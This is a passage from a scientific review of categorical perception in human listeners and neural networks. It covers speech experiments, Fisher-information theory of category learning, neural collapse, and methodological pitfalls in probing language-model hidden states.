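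People switched from clicking on "b" words to clicking on "p" words at a voice onset time of about 17 milliseconds. The researchers then analysed only the trials where people gave the usual response for that sound. On trials where people clicked on the bomb, they looked at the palm more often as the voice onset time approached the boundary. The same trend appeared among the "p" words. It remained when the researchers dropped the two steps next to the boundary, and it lasted for more than a second after the word began.

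Keeping only the trials with matching clicks removes most of those in which people misheard a sound near the boundary as the other word. Such trials could make categorical hearing look gradual. Listeners could still have wavered between two discrete interpretations before clicking, and eye movements can't rule this out because at any moment the eyes are either on the palm or not. Apfelbaum and colleagues consider such wavering implausible and cite a mouse-tracking experiment as evidence against it.

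The experiment also shows how much a curve depends on the task. Another 17 people labelled the syllables "ba" and "pa" on the same range of voice onset times. Their switch point, 17.5 milliseconds, was almost the same as for words, but their identification function was clearly steeper. When McMurray and colleagues replaced the pictures with letter buttons and told people to listen for the first sound, the gradual effect in the eye movements became much weaker.

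Ratings give similar results. People rate sounds near the boundary as poorer examples of "b" even when they would label them "b", although they might partly be judging the quality of the voice. When listeners mark where a sound falls on a line between "b" and "p", some use the whole line and others mostly its ends. *Consistency in phonetic categorization predicts successful speech-in-noise perception* (2025) describes some listeners as gradient and others as discrete. It measures this difference by the slope of the identification function, which Apfelbaum and colleagues consider unreliable for this purpose. But it also measures how consistently each person responds to the same sound, which helps to distinguish graded hearing from random variation in their responses.

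Brain recordings let researchers study earlier stages of processing. In *Continuous Perception and Graded Categorization*, Toscano and colleagues (2010) recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people listened for a rare word in a series. The N1, a wave about 100 milliseconds after a sound begins, changed roughly linearly with voice onset time, regardless of the sound's category. The P3, a wave at about 450 milliseconds that the researchers associate with categorisation, also differed between sounds in the same category. Fine detail was therefore available both before and during categorisation.

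One brain response does look categorical. This mismatch response occurs when an unexpected sound interrupts a series of similar sounds, and it is usually larger when the sounds differ more. Rhodes, Han and Hestvik (2019), in *Phonological memory traces do not contain phonetic information*, used background sounds with voice onset times of 75, 80 and 85 milliseconds and found no effect of their distance from the unexpected sound. They conclude that the memory trace behind the response contains only the category. But the background sounds differed by at most 10 milliseconds and were all far from the boundary, so the study could have missed a small effect. Even if this memory trace is categorical, other stages of processing may keep more detail about the sound.

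### Categories in recordings from the cortex

The best-known neural evidence for categories comes from patients who were awake during brain surgery. In *Categorical speech representation in human superior temporal gyrus*, Chang, Rieger and colleagues (2010) placed 64 electrodes on the surface of a speech area in each of four patients. The patients listened passively to a 14-step continuum from "ba" through "da" to "ga", modelled on the one from 1957, and heard each syllable 25 times. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish pairs of syllables using the recordings, and used its accuracy to measure the distance between neural responses.

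Between about 110 and 150 milliseconds after the sound began, the responses formed three groups that matched the patients' labels. The classifier couldn't separate the first four syllables from one another, but it separated syllables 7 and 11 well. The distances between responses were also largest near the perceptual boundaries, and their pattern correlated with the patients' own discrimination at 0.66. Nobody asked the patients to choose a label during the recordings, so a forced response can't explain the grouping.

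The grouping itself is weaker evidence than it looks. Chang and colleagues pooled neighbouring syllables to get more trials per comparison, which left 13 points to sort. They used k-means, a clustering method that requires the number of groups to be set in advance, and it put four points in the first group, five in the second and four in the third. This is one of the three best ways to divide 13 evenly spaced points on a line into three groups, so an even continuum could have given the same result. The larger distances near the boundaries are stronger evidence. However, with only 25 repetitions of each sound, a failure to separate two syllables doesn't show that the responses to them were identical.

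A later study of the same part of the brain found both categories and finer detail. Fox, Leonard and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation of a temporal speech cue to a spatial neural code*, recorded from seven patients who labelled syllables with voice onset times from 0 to 50 milliseconds. At 49 sites, response strength depended on voice onset time. Of these, 33 responded more to "b" and 16 more to "p". Both kinds of site also gave graded responses within their preferred category. Sites that preferred "p" responded more strongly at 50 milliseconds than at 30, but their responses did not reliably differ between 0 and 20. Someone who recorded only from the "p" sites would conclude that the brain had discarded the differences among "b" sounds, when that information was in other sites a few millimetres away.

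*Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* compares the results of Toscano and Chang and describes the evidence at about 100 milliseconds as mixed. This could be because Toscano and colleagues varied voicing and recorded at the scalp, where signals from many areas mix, while Chang and colleagues varied the place in the mouth where the consonant forms and recorded from one small area. Fox and colleagues' sites have a preferred category but respond in a graded way within it, so they most resemble clusters that keep detail.

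### How much of categorical perception survives

McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, argues that the effect is an artefact of task demands, and that speech researchers widely know this but other cognitive scientists don't. The original inference depended on the belief that discrimination tasks don't require categorisation. If they do, the match between the two curves shows only that people used labels in both tasks. McMurray concludes that 50 years of discrimination, priming, eye-tracking and brain-response experiments have refuted the strongest forms of categorical perception and given little strong evidence for any form. In priming experiments, for example, hearing "king" speeds up the response to the related word "queen", but less so when the first sound of "king" is close to "g". McMurray argues that listeners keep this fine detail because it is useful. Someone who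 has provisionally heard "beach" can more easily revise it to "peach" if the first sound was close to "p" and the brain has kept a record of that.

Goldstone and Hendrickson accept that people discriminate within categories better than chance, and defend only the weaker claim that they do better still across a boundary. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who edited a 1987 volume on the subject, distinguishes categorical perception from mere sorting by whether the categories warp internal distances. Everything McMurray cites against a category-only code is compatible with such warping.

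The best evidence for the weaker form comes from categories that people learn. In an experiment by Goldstone, people learned to sort 16 squares, which combined four levels of brightness with four sizes, by either brightness or size. Afterwards they judged whether pairs of squares were identical. Those who had sorted by brightness became better at detecting differences in brightness, especially between the second and third levels, where the category boundary lay. Natural sensitivity at that point can't explain the improvement, because people who had sorted by size didn't show it. Goldstone and Hendrickson also report that expert musicians, but not novices, showed a categorical effect for pitch.

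It is still unclear whether such learning changes perception or only later judgment. In a study of English and Russian speakers, the advantage for colours from different categories disappeared when people did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial one, which suggests that silent naming was helping them. On the other side, de Leeuw, Andrews and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Categorization on Perceptual Judgment are Robust*, tested newly learned visual categories with similarity ratings, same/different judgments and a variant of ABX, and found effects that were robust across the tasks. This is evidence against the effects being an artefact of one task, although people could have used the new labels in all three.

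McMurray's own work gives some support to the weaker form. *On the locus of individual differences in perceptual flexibility* (2021), written with Kapnoula, reports that the N1 followed the speech continuum linearly, but also presents evidence of perceptual warping and links it to differences between listeners. Overall, the human evidence is strong against category-only encoding of speech but much less settled on warping, which may vary with the person, the kind of sound and the amount of training.

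### What a network would have to show

A researcher applying the test to a language model needs discrimination that is neither perfect nor at chance. Suppose the model has to say which of two inputs is larger, and each input produces an internal value with bell-curve noise. The model is then correct with probability Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the internal distance between the inputs. If d′ is 1 within a category and 2 across the boundary, accuracy rises from 76% to 92%, which is easy to detect. If d′ is 5 and 10 instead, the distance still doubles, but accuracy rises only from 99.98% to practically 100%, and the researcher would need thousands of trials to see even one extra error within the category. The chat models in Cacioli's study present this difficulty because they compared numbers almost perfectly on both sides of the digit boundary. The problem is similar near chance, where raising d′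 from 0.02 to 0.04 changes accuracy by about half a percentage point.

Smaller steps don't necessarily help with text. A model that reads "22.1 °C" and "22.2 °C" receives different symbols, and can tell them apart by comparing digits without forming a graded representation of temperature. It can also solve an ABX problem by finding the two strings that match. Images and recorded sounds are closer to the stimuli in the speech experiments, as are quantities a model has to estimate, such as the number of objects in a crowded picture.

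A fixed prompt always gives the same hidden states, so the researcher also has to add variation, either by placing each input in many different sentences or by adding random noise to the input or the activations. Since d′ measures distance relative to noise, a peak at the boundary could mean that the noise is smaller there, not that the distance is larger. The researcher should measure distance and noise separately, which is possible because a network's hidden states are available.

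The wording should not encourage the model to compare labels. A model that first writes "A is cold, B is cold" is like the listener in the fourth column of the table, and may show a peak even if its hidden states are evenly spaced. Asking for a direct answer in a prompt that doesn't mention the categories reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the model could still form the labels in its hidden states.

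A peak should also lie at the model's own switch point and be higher than the general scale of the quantity predicts. The chinchilla results show why a match between peak and boundary in one place isn't enough, since sensitivity may be high there for other reasons. A better control, based on Goldstone's squares, is to teach different categories on the same continuum and check whether the region of high sensitivity moves with the boundary. With networks, researchers can choose the categories before training and measure the internal distances before and after.

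## How learning categories stretches internal distances

In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) predict the result of such a before-and-after comparison. They argue that learning to sort inputs into categories should make a network most sensitive to small changes around the boundary, where the category is most uncertain. Their theory began as an explanation of categorical perception in people and animals, and they have since tested it on artificial networks.

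### What a classifier should be sensitive to

The theory measures sensitivity by Fisher information. Suppose that noise makes a layer's activations slightly different each time it receives the same input x. The layer's Fisher information, F_code(x), measures how quickly the distribution of those activations changes as x changes. For one neuron with an average response f(x) and bell-curve noise of constant standard deviation σ, it is

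F_code(x) = (f′(x)/σ)²

where f′(x) is the slope of the response. Neurons with independent noise add their contributions. An ideal observer of the layer can tell apart two inputs a small distance δ apart with a sensitivity of d′ = δ√F_code(x). A slope of 3 and a σ of 0.5, for example, give a Fisher information of 36, so inputs 0.1 apart have a d′ of 0.6.

Category information, F_cat(x), describes the task rather than the network. It measures how quickly the probabilities of the categories change with x. With two categories, and p for the probability of one of them, it is p′²/(p(1 − p)). If p follows a logistic curve of slope k, then p′ = kp(1 − p), and

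F_cat(x) = k²p(1 − p)

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the correct category a low probability. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal split the average loss into a part that depends on the readout and a part that depends only on the hidden states. For a layer with many neurons and little noise that already represents the relevant dimension x, the hidden-state part is

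½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx

where P(x) is how common each input is. Deep inside a category, a small error about x barely changes the probability of the category, so it costs little. Near the boundary the same error can turn a probable "4" into a probable "9". A network with limited sensitivity therefore does best to concentrate it near the boundary.

The table shows the category information for k = 2.

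| Distance of x from the boundary | p | F_cat | Length of an internal step, relative to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The last column assumes that F_code is proportional to F_cat. It measures steps in units of the noise, so their length is proportional to √F_code. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal derive the proportionality between F_code and F_cat for one kind of limit on the network's information, and note that other limits give other relationships. If the network's average F_code is fixed instead, the best allocation makes F_code proportional to √F_cat. The step at p = 0.98 is then 0.53 times as long as the step at the boundary.

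Under either limit, the steps shrink smoothly and never reach zero. The theory therefore predicts stretched spacing along a continuous scale, which is arrangement (b) of the four described at the start. It does not support category-only states, arrangement (d). The cost would grow without limit if F_code fell to zero where the category was still slightly uncertain. But if F_code matches F_cat exactly, all the inputs beyond p = 0.98 on one side, however far they extend, are compressed into 9% of the internal line's length. An experimenter with a noisy measurement could easily mistake that for a single point.

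Sensitivity needn't peak exactly at the boundary. If one category is more spread out than the other, the peak moves towards it. In one of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's examples, two bell-shaped categories have centres at −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9. Their formulas put the boundary at about −0.09 and the peak at about 0.005, so the two differ by 5% of the distance between the centres. A small mismatch between a model's switch point and its region of greatest sensitivity is therefore not evidence against the theory.

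### From a handwritten 4 to a 9

*Categorical Perception: A Groundwork for Deep Learning* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2021) tested the prediction with pictures that changed gradually from one digit into another. Averaging the pixels of a 4 and a 9 would only superimpose them, so the paper used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Moving in small steps between the compressed versions of the two digits, and rebuilding an image at each step, gave a continuum in which every picture still looked like handwriting.

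They then trained a different network, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, to classify all ten digits from 60,000 images. They compared the hidden states of neighbouring pictures using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two states. Before training, this distance was roughly constant along the continuum. After training, it had a clear peak at the boundary between 4 and 9, which was more pronounced in the later layer. Uneven steps between the pictures can't easily explain the peak, since the same pictures produced none in the untrained network.

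Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2023), in *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning*, repeated the comparison using Fisher information itself, on a 31-picture continuum. They had to add noise to the last hidden layer because Fisher information is defined only for a noisy code. Averaged over ten trained networks, the Fisher information also peaked at the boundary and followed the cosine distance closely.

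The 2025 paper extends the mathematics to any number of categories and to inputs that vary in several ways at once. With two categories, only one direction at each point carries category information, and it runs straight across the boundary. A classifier doesn't need to keep differences that run parallel to the boundary, such as pen-stroke thickness if it doesn't help distinguish a 4 from a 9. The paper also reports peaks on a continuum from 1 to 7 and in a network with four hidden layers. Many individual neurons responded smoothly along the continuum, with their steepest slopes around the transition. Stretched spacing should produce this pattern, whereas in a layer that encoded only the category, every neuron's response would be flat on both sides of a jump.

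Results with photographs were more mixed. In the 2021 experiments, a deeper network learned to distinguish cats from dogs with about 95% accuracy. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested it on a ring of 28 pictures that changed from a dog to a cat, a second cat, a second dog and back to the first dog. In the early layers, distances mostly followed visible changes in the picture rather than the categories, and the largest came where a tongue appeared. In the last convolutional layers (convolutional layers apply the same small filters all over an image), distances were stretched and peaked at the boundary between cats and dogs, but pictures of the same animal were still separated. In the last hidden layer, only pictures on opposite sides of the boundary were clearly distinguishable, so that layer represented little more than the category.

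Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, found the same stretching in deep image classifiers, and even in networks that learned without category labels. They also proved that very wide networks with random weights treat the input space in a highly symmetric way, so the unevenness comes from learning.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal acknowledge that their derivation assumes the network learns from the true distribution of inputs rather than a finite sample. It also relies on noise, which a language model answering a fixed prompt doesn't have, although some training methods inject it. Their experiments are evidence that the prediction holds beyond the conditions the proof assumes, at least for image classifiers.

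### Small networks that turn angles into bits

With real images, it is hard to specify what a network should compute. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) instead trained small networks on logical functions of two angles. An angle counted as "true" in one half of the circle and "false" in the other. For the function XOR, the network had to output 1 if exactly one angle was true, and 0 otherwise. It received the sine and cosine of each angle and had a hidden layer of four neurons.

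They measured stretching with the pullback metric, which translates distances between hidden states back into the terms of the input. Let z be the hidden state for the angles θ₁ and θ₂. The metric is a small table with the entries

G_ij = (∂z/∂θ_i) · (∂z/∂θ_j)

The entry G₁₁ is the squared distance z moves per unit change in θ₁, so a large value means the network stretches the space there. The entry G₁₂ shows whether changes in the two angles move z in related directions. If every neuron had independent noise with the same standard deviation σ, dividing G by σ² would give the Fisher information.

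A single neuron can show how stretching arises. Let its activation be z = tanh(3 sin θ), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The category boundaries lie at 0° and 180°. A one-degree step at 0° moves z about 6 times as far as the same step at 30°, and about 90 times as far as at 60°. The neuron outputs 0.905 at 30° and 0.989 at 60°, so its output is almost two-valued but still differs between these angles. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, report the same kind of stretching in a network trained to assign 1 to one half of a circle and −1 to the other.

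In Brandon and colleagues' networks, the hidden layer stretched the space near each angle's boundaries and compressed it elsewhere. This made each angle a nearly binary variable, and later computation combined the two. The results for AND, which requires both angles to be true, separate these stages. When θ₂ is false, the answer is 0 whatever θ₁ is. The hidden layer still stretched the space where θ₁ changed from false to true, but the output changed sharply only where the answer changed. A network can therefore have a sharp internal boundary that doesn't appear in its answers to a particular question.

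These networks also lost almost all of some information. With the boundaries at 0° and 180°, the category depends only on the sine of the angle, and the trained network gave the cosines weights close to zero. Since 60° and 120° have the same sine, their hidden states were nearly identical. A researcher who compared only these two angles might conclude that the network stored only the category, although it represented 10° and 60° differently.

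This layout depends on the size of the network's initial weights and on its depth. Networks with small initial weights learned the simple folded arrangement and applied the function correctly to a region of angles that Brandon and colleagues had left out of training. Those with large initial weights kept a largely random, high-dimensional layout and failed on that region. A network with one hidden layer learned XOR about as well as one with two, but it had to combine the two stages, which produced a more complicated pattern of stretching.

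Adding noise to the angles during training weakened the effect. The outputs changed more gradually near the boundaries and closely matched the true probability of each answer given a noisy angle. The metric became smaller at the boundaries and varied less across them. The formula for category information may explain why. When k = 2, category information is 1 at the boundary and 0.08 at a point 1.95 units away, a ratio of about 13. If noise halves k, these values become 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio drops to 2.3.

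By this reasoning, vague categories should stretch internal distances less than precise ones. In Cacioli's comparison, language models showed extra distance at the two-digit boundary but not clearly between "cold" and "hot", which is at least consistent with this.

### Binary neurons in larger networks

Larger classifiers may also depend heavily on binary variables. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated each neuron's output into its sign and size. In sufficiently deep and wide image classifiers, they could classify new pictures about as well as the full network did by using only the signs in the last hidden layer and finding the training pictures with the most similar signs.

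They then flipped 20% of the signs in every layer of the networks without changing the sizes, and accuracy fell to chance. In a separate test, they replaced every size with a random number but kept the original signs. Residual networks (which have connections that skip over layers) still classified 93–95% of pictures correctly. Plain networks lost between 2 and 36 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the function their neurons applied.

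This is strong evidence that category decisions depend more on signs than on sizes. However, the comparison is somewhat biased towards signs, because Göring and colleagues restored the correct signs at every layer after randomising the sizes, while errors from flipped signs could spread to later layers. They measured only classification accuracy, so the sizes could still carry detail that isn't needed to assign the labels.

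A layer can also be graded even if each of its neurons is binary. If 1,000 neurons have different cutoffs along a continuum, and each is positive when x is above its cutoff, their signs distinguish 1,001 ranges of x. The number of signs that differ between two inputs measures the distance between them. If more of the cutoffs lie near the category boundary, this distance grows faster there, so the spacing between inputs is stretched around the boundary. Göring and colleagues found that inputs from the same class tended to have similar patterns of signs, not that they all had the same pattern.

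### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, in which the last-layer states of each class shrink towards a point, is the best apparent example of states that encode only the category. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as suppressing all other information about the class.

Collapse happens because training usually continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. The loss can still fall if the correct logit rises further above the others. For a hidden state of limited length, the direction that widens this gap most is the same for every member of the class. The standard theory treats each hidden state as free to move anywhere, so all members of a class end up at the same point. But a real network must compute its states from its inputs, and two different pictures produce different activations going into the last layers.

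In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) analysed a three-layer network and included its inputs, which earlier theory had left out. They proved that how close the states come to collapse depends on the remaining loss and on how close training is to convergence. Any real training run therefore reaches collapse only approximately. Harder tasks also leave more variation within classes. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them ranges from about 0.0001 for handwritten digits to more than 1 for a difficult set of photographs.

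Even small differences that remain within a category can be informative. Yang and colleagues recovered ten classes from a network trained with those classes merged into five labels. During training, the network's internal states first formed ten groups, following the visible differences between pictures, and later drew together into five, following the labels.

The original groups don't always survive merging. Yang and colleagues still saw them in two families of network but not in a third, VGG. The result also depended on how alike the merged classes were. In a dataset with more classes, arranged in natural groupings, the network separated buses from bicycles but mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. Neighbouring inputs on a continuum are more like crabs and lobsters than like airplanes and dogs. The recovery of the ten classes is therefore weaker evidence than it first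 appears that a classifier would preserve the difference between 10 and 15 °C.

Later work adds evidence that labels can erase such structure. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) concludes from a theoretical analysis that a network trained on broad labels can barely detect the features of subclasses by the end of training. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small language models on artificial languages. One language had eight labels, and an input such as "dark red, small circle" was labelled "red circle". After 30 passes through the data, labels that shared a colour or shape had similar hidden states. After 10,000 passes, this similarity had faded, and the states mainly reflected whether two inputs had the same label.

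The largest models went furthest in both directions, so the early structure wasn't a sign of limited capacity. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the structure seen in earlier image experiments may also be temporary. Yang and colleagues stopped training after 1,000 passes, so their results don't rule this out. But the two experiments used different data and networks. Zhao and colleagues also mostly tracked similarities between labels, while Yang and colleagues looked for differences within each label. Even in the artificial languages, collapse was generally strongest near the readout, and earlier layers could retain the structure.

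*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists what complete collapse normally requires: few classes relative to the size of the hidden state, equally common classes, labels without noise, and training that continues past zero error. Ordinary language models, which are trained to predict the next word, meet none of these conditions. The vocabulary is large, some words are far more common than others, and the same text can continue in several ways.

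*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) grouped the last-layer states of 14 language models by the next token, meaning the word or piece of a word that came next in the text. In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variation was between states with the same next token, and only 4–12% was between broad categories of token. In the other model, which had an abnormal geometry, the share between states with the same next token was still 69%.

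For categories with two members, Abrahao also proved a lower limit on the total variation within the category, which includes the differences between its two tokens. Suppose "chilly" and "freezing" form a category, and the context determines which is more likely. If every context that calls for this category had the same hidden state, the model would have to give "chilly" the same probability in each. The more informative the context is about the choice, the more the states must differ. The limit therefore rules out complete collapse wherever the model uses context to choose within a category, but it doesn't show that the remaining variation includes any particular quantity, such as the temperature of some water.

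### When the readout ignores what remains

The usual measure of collapse is the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them, so it can't show whether the variation left within a class is organised. Suppose two classes are 1 unit apart, and each contains two subgroups 0.01 apart with a scatter of 0.001. The ratio is about 0.0001, as low as for handwritten digits, yet the subgroups are 10 standard deviations apart and a probe could separate them almost perfectly.

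Whether the network uses this detail depends on its direction as well as its size. ResNet-18, the type of network Yang and colleagues used for their main result, normally has 512 numbers in its last hidden state. With five labels, the differences between logits depend on at most four directions in that space, so movement in the other 508 leaves the answer unchanged. *BioCLIP 2* (2025), which describes a model that matches pictures of organisms to their scientific names, reports a similar layout, in which variation within a species survived in directions at right angles to the differences between species.

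The last layer of a classifier feeds only the readout. If the leftover variation within categories lies in directions the readout ignores, the network behaves on that task exactly as it would if its states encoded only the category. A new readout, like the one Yang and colleagues attached, can still use that variation.

Small variation in an earlier layer may matter a great deal, because the next layer can multiply it by a large weight. Without noise, and within the limits of numerical precision, a difference of 0.01 is as usable as a difference of 1. The size of the variation is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and only an intervention can show how much it matters.

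A language model's readout assigns probabilities to many thousands of tokens, so a direction that has no effect on the choice between "hot" and "cold" may change the probability of "lukewarm" or "boiling". Even if the last layer represented 10 and 15 °C identically just before the answer "cold", the model could still use the difference in its next sentence, because it would draw on the states of earlier layers.

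## Reading hidden states with probes and distance comparisons

Researchers usually study how hidden states are arranged by using probes or measuring the distances between states. Both methods can show a category boundary where the states have none.

### Why a probe's curve looks categorical

Suppose the hidden states for water temperatures lie evenly along a straight line. The state for temperature x is then h₀ + xu, where u is a step of one degree. A researcher trains a probe to label each state "cold" or "hot", usually with logistic regression, which computes

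P(hot) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. For evenly spaced states, w · h + b equals k(x − c), where k = w · u. So the probe produces the same S-shaped curve as a graded readout, even though the states contain no boundary.

The steepness of the curve also comes from the probe. If every training example up to 24 °C is labelled "cold" and every one from 25 °C is labelled "hot", a steeper curve always fits the labels better, so the gain k keeps growing unless the researcher stops training or penalises large weights. With a switch point of 24.5 °C and a gain of 0.2, the probe assigns "hot" a probability of 29% at 20 °C and 75% at 30 °C. With a gain of 2, it assigns 0.01% and 99.998% to the same states.

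Regression probes, which predict a number, can mislead in the opposite direction, because an accurate prediction shows that the value is present but not how the states are spaced. Suppose one activation is 0 for cold water and 1 for hot water, and another is 0.01 times the temperature. The states form two tight clusters, with 10 and 15 °C only 0.05 apart and 22 and 27 °C about 1 apart. But a probe that multiplies the second activation by 100 recovers every temperature exactly. A probe can also recover a value from states that lie on a curve. If one activation is x and another is x², the step from 9 to 10 is about six times as long as the step from 1 to 2, but the probe can read x from the first activation alone.

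### More dimensions than inputs

A probe can also succeed when there is no pattern to find. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli trained probes on the 4,096-dimensional hidden states for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. The probes' predictions matched the targets perfectly at every layer (R² = 1.0). But a linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always match 26 targets, even shuffled ones, because it has far more weights than values to fit. Cacioli acknowledges this and notes that it made the fit useless for choosing a layer.

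Category labels have the same problem. In Cacioli's study of the digit boundary, a probe for "one digit or two" was 100% accurate at every middle layer tested. But a linear probe in thousands of dimensions can normally learn any of the 131,072 ways to assign two labels to the 17 numbers from 4 to 20, including odd versus even.

A fairer test holds back some of the values, because holding back only sentences would leave the same numbers in training. For example, the digit probe could be trained on 4 to 8 and 12 to 20, then tested on 9, 10 and 11. A probe would also pass this test if the states were evenly spaced, so the researcher should also train probes on false boundaries, such as one at 15. If those probes do equally well, the success at 10 is not evidence of a special boundary.

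Researchers can test for finer detail within a category with a separate probe, by training a regression on some values from one side of the boundary and testing it on others from the same side. If the states encoded only the category, the probe would give the same prediction for every value on that side.

### Continua in speech models

Experiments on speech models can more closely parallel those on human listeners. In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) studied Wav2Vec2, a network that learns by filling in hidden stretches of recordings and can then be trained to transcribe speech. They made 11-step continua from "l" to "r" in nonsense syllables. The transcribing version's output switched from favouring the letter L to favouring R at step 5, near the middle. The switch came at step 4 after a "t" and at step 6 after an "s". Human listeners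 have a similar bias, since English words can begin with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr".

At some of the middle steps, L and R both had low probabilities and the model's top choice was a different character. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema compared only L and R, to imitate a forced choice, so the clean switch is partly a result of the scoring. A researcher who ignored "lukewarm" and compared only "hot" and "cold" would create the same effect.

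Their probes distinguished "l" from "r" in new recordings with 90–99% accuracy in trained networks and 62–71% accuracy in networks with random weights. Even an untrained network preserves some of the differences in the sound, so the fair baseline for a probe is higher than chance.

They also used a measure that needs no training. It compares a state's cosine distance D from each end of the continuum:

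similarity to "r" = 1 − D(x, r) / (D(x, r) + D(x, l))

This measure can produce an S-shaped curve even when the states are at evenly spaced angles, because cosine distance grows with the square of the angle when angles are small. The state a quarter of the way from "l" to "r" is then nine times as far from "r" as from "l", so its similarity to "r" is 10% instead of 25%. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema's main result still holds because it concerns how far the curve moves between contexts, not its shape.

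Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, applied both methods to Mandarin, in which the pitch of a syllable distinguishes words. They used recordings of 40 speakers to make about 13,700 continua, each with 14 steps from tone 4, which falls from a high pitch, to tone 3, which starts low. After a syllable that ends high, speakers start tone 3 higher than usual, and listeners compensate by hearing more of the continuum as tone 3. Kirby and colleagues ran the continua through two versions of Wav2Vec2, one trained only on unlabelled speech and the other also trained on transcripts.

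The distance measure showed no compensation at any layer of the version trained without transcripts, and a small amount in the version trained with them. The probes showed some compensation in both versions. Kirby and colleagues attribute these effects to supervised training, because both the transcripts and the probes' training labels supply the tone categories. If they are right, part of the category effect came from the probes. They write that a successful probe shows that the categories are "accessible", which is a weaker claim than that the model encodes them.

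When the syllables were presented alone, the probes didn't produce the expected S-shaped curve at any layer. A category probe produces this curve only if the hidden states along the continuum vary in the direction the probe has learned. These probes were trained on syllables in whole utterances, where the hidden states also carry information about neighbouring sounds. So the lack of an S-shaped curve is no better evidence for graded states than an S-shaped curve is for categories.

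De Heer Kloots and Zuidema did find a context effect in a version of Wav2Vec2 trained without transcripts. Both results can be right. Kirby and colleagues point out that pitch also depends on the speaker and on intonation, which may make it harder for a network to learn how one tone affects the next.

Some controls can separate a trained network's contribution from the probe's. In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe on another speech model, HuBERT, could group the "p" in "speak" with the "p" in "peak". English speakers treat the two as the same phoneme, although the "p" in "speak" sounds much like the "b" in "beak". A probe could group them just by detecting the "s", so the researchers made it separate out a third group of sounds that also follow "s". With all dimensions available, the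 probe was almost perfect on the trained model and above chance on a network with random weights.

They then reduced the number of dimensions to a point where probes could still tell consonants from vowels but did poorly at something the states shouldn't reveal, such as the type of a sound several places away. That left 16 dimensions for the speech-trained model, which now outperformed the versions with random weights or training on other sounds. Choosing the limit this way makes a probe's success more informative.

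Evidence on whether speech models keep detail within a category comes from Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*. They averaged a model's hidden states for voiced consonants such as "b" and subtracted the average for voiceless ones such as "p" to get a voicing direction. They added different multiples of this direction to the hidden states for individual sounds, then used a separately trained network to turn the results back into audio. As the multiple increased, the vocal folds began to vibrate progressively earlier after a "b". They found gradual changes for all eight features they tested, though some levelled off at the extremes, and concluded that the model represents these features as continua.

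This is good evidence that the space between "b" and "p" is orderly, but weaker evidence about where real sounds lie in it. A smooth converter would produce gradual audio along the line between two clusters even if natural sounds never produced states in the gap. A probe for voice onset time, trained and tested on different values within "b", would address that question more directly.

### Comparing tables of distances

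Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between hidden states with the distances that different hypotheses predict. The table shows three of these predictions, called templates, for four numbers with a possible boundary between 9 and 10. For simplicity, it treats the numbers as evenly spaced, and the mixed template adds one unit to the distance between any two numbers on opposite sides of the boundary.

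| Pair | Continuous | Category only | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 and 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 and 11 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 and 11 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The researcher measures the real distances and correlates them with each column. Most studies use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances from shortest to longest.

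The templates resemble one another. Even if the states were perfectly evenly spaced, their distances would have a correlation of 0.67 with the category-only template, because pairs that cross a boundary tend to be further apart anyway. A fairly high correlation with that template is therefore no evidence for categories. The continuous and mixed templates correlate at 0.95, so states that matched the mixed template perfectly would correlate with it only 0.05 more than with the continuous one. Small differences between templates can be meaningful, but interpreting them requires controls.

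The distances also aren't independent. Twenty-six numbers form 325 pairs, and each number appears in 25 of them, so one unusual state affects many distances. The Mantel test allows for this by repeatedly shuffling the numbers and recalculating the correlation, thousands of times in all. The real correlation is significant if the shuffled data rarely match it.

### The step from 9 to 10

Cacioli's digit study applied this method to six language models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. It compared a continuous template, based on the logarithm of each number, with a mixed one. The table shows the mixed template's average correlation minus the continuous template's, as a range over the six models.

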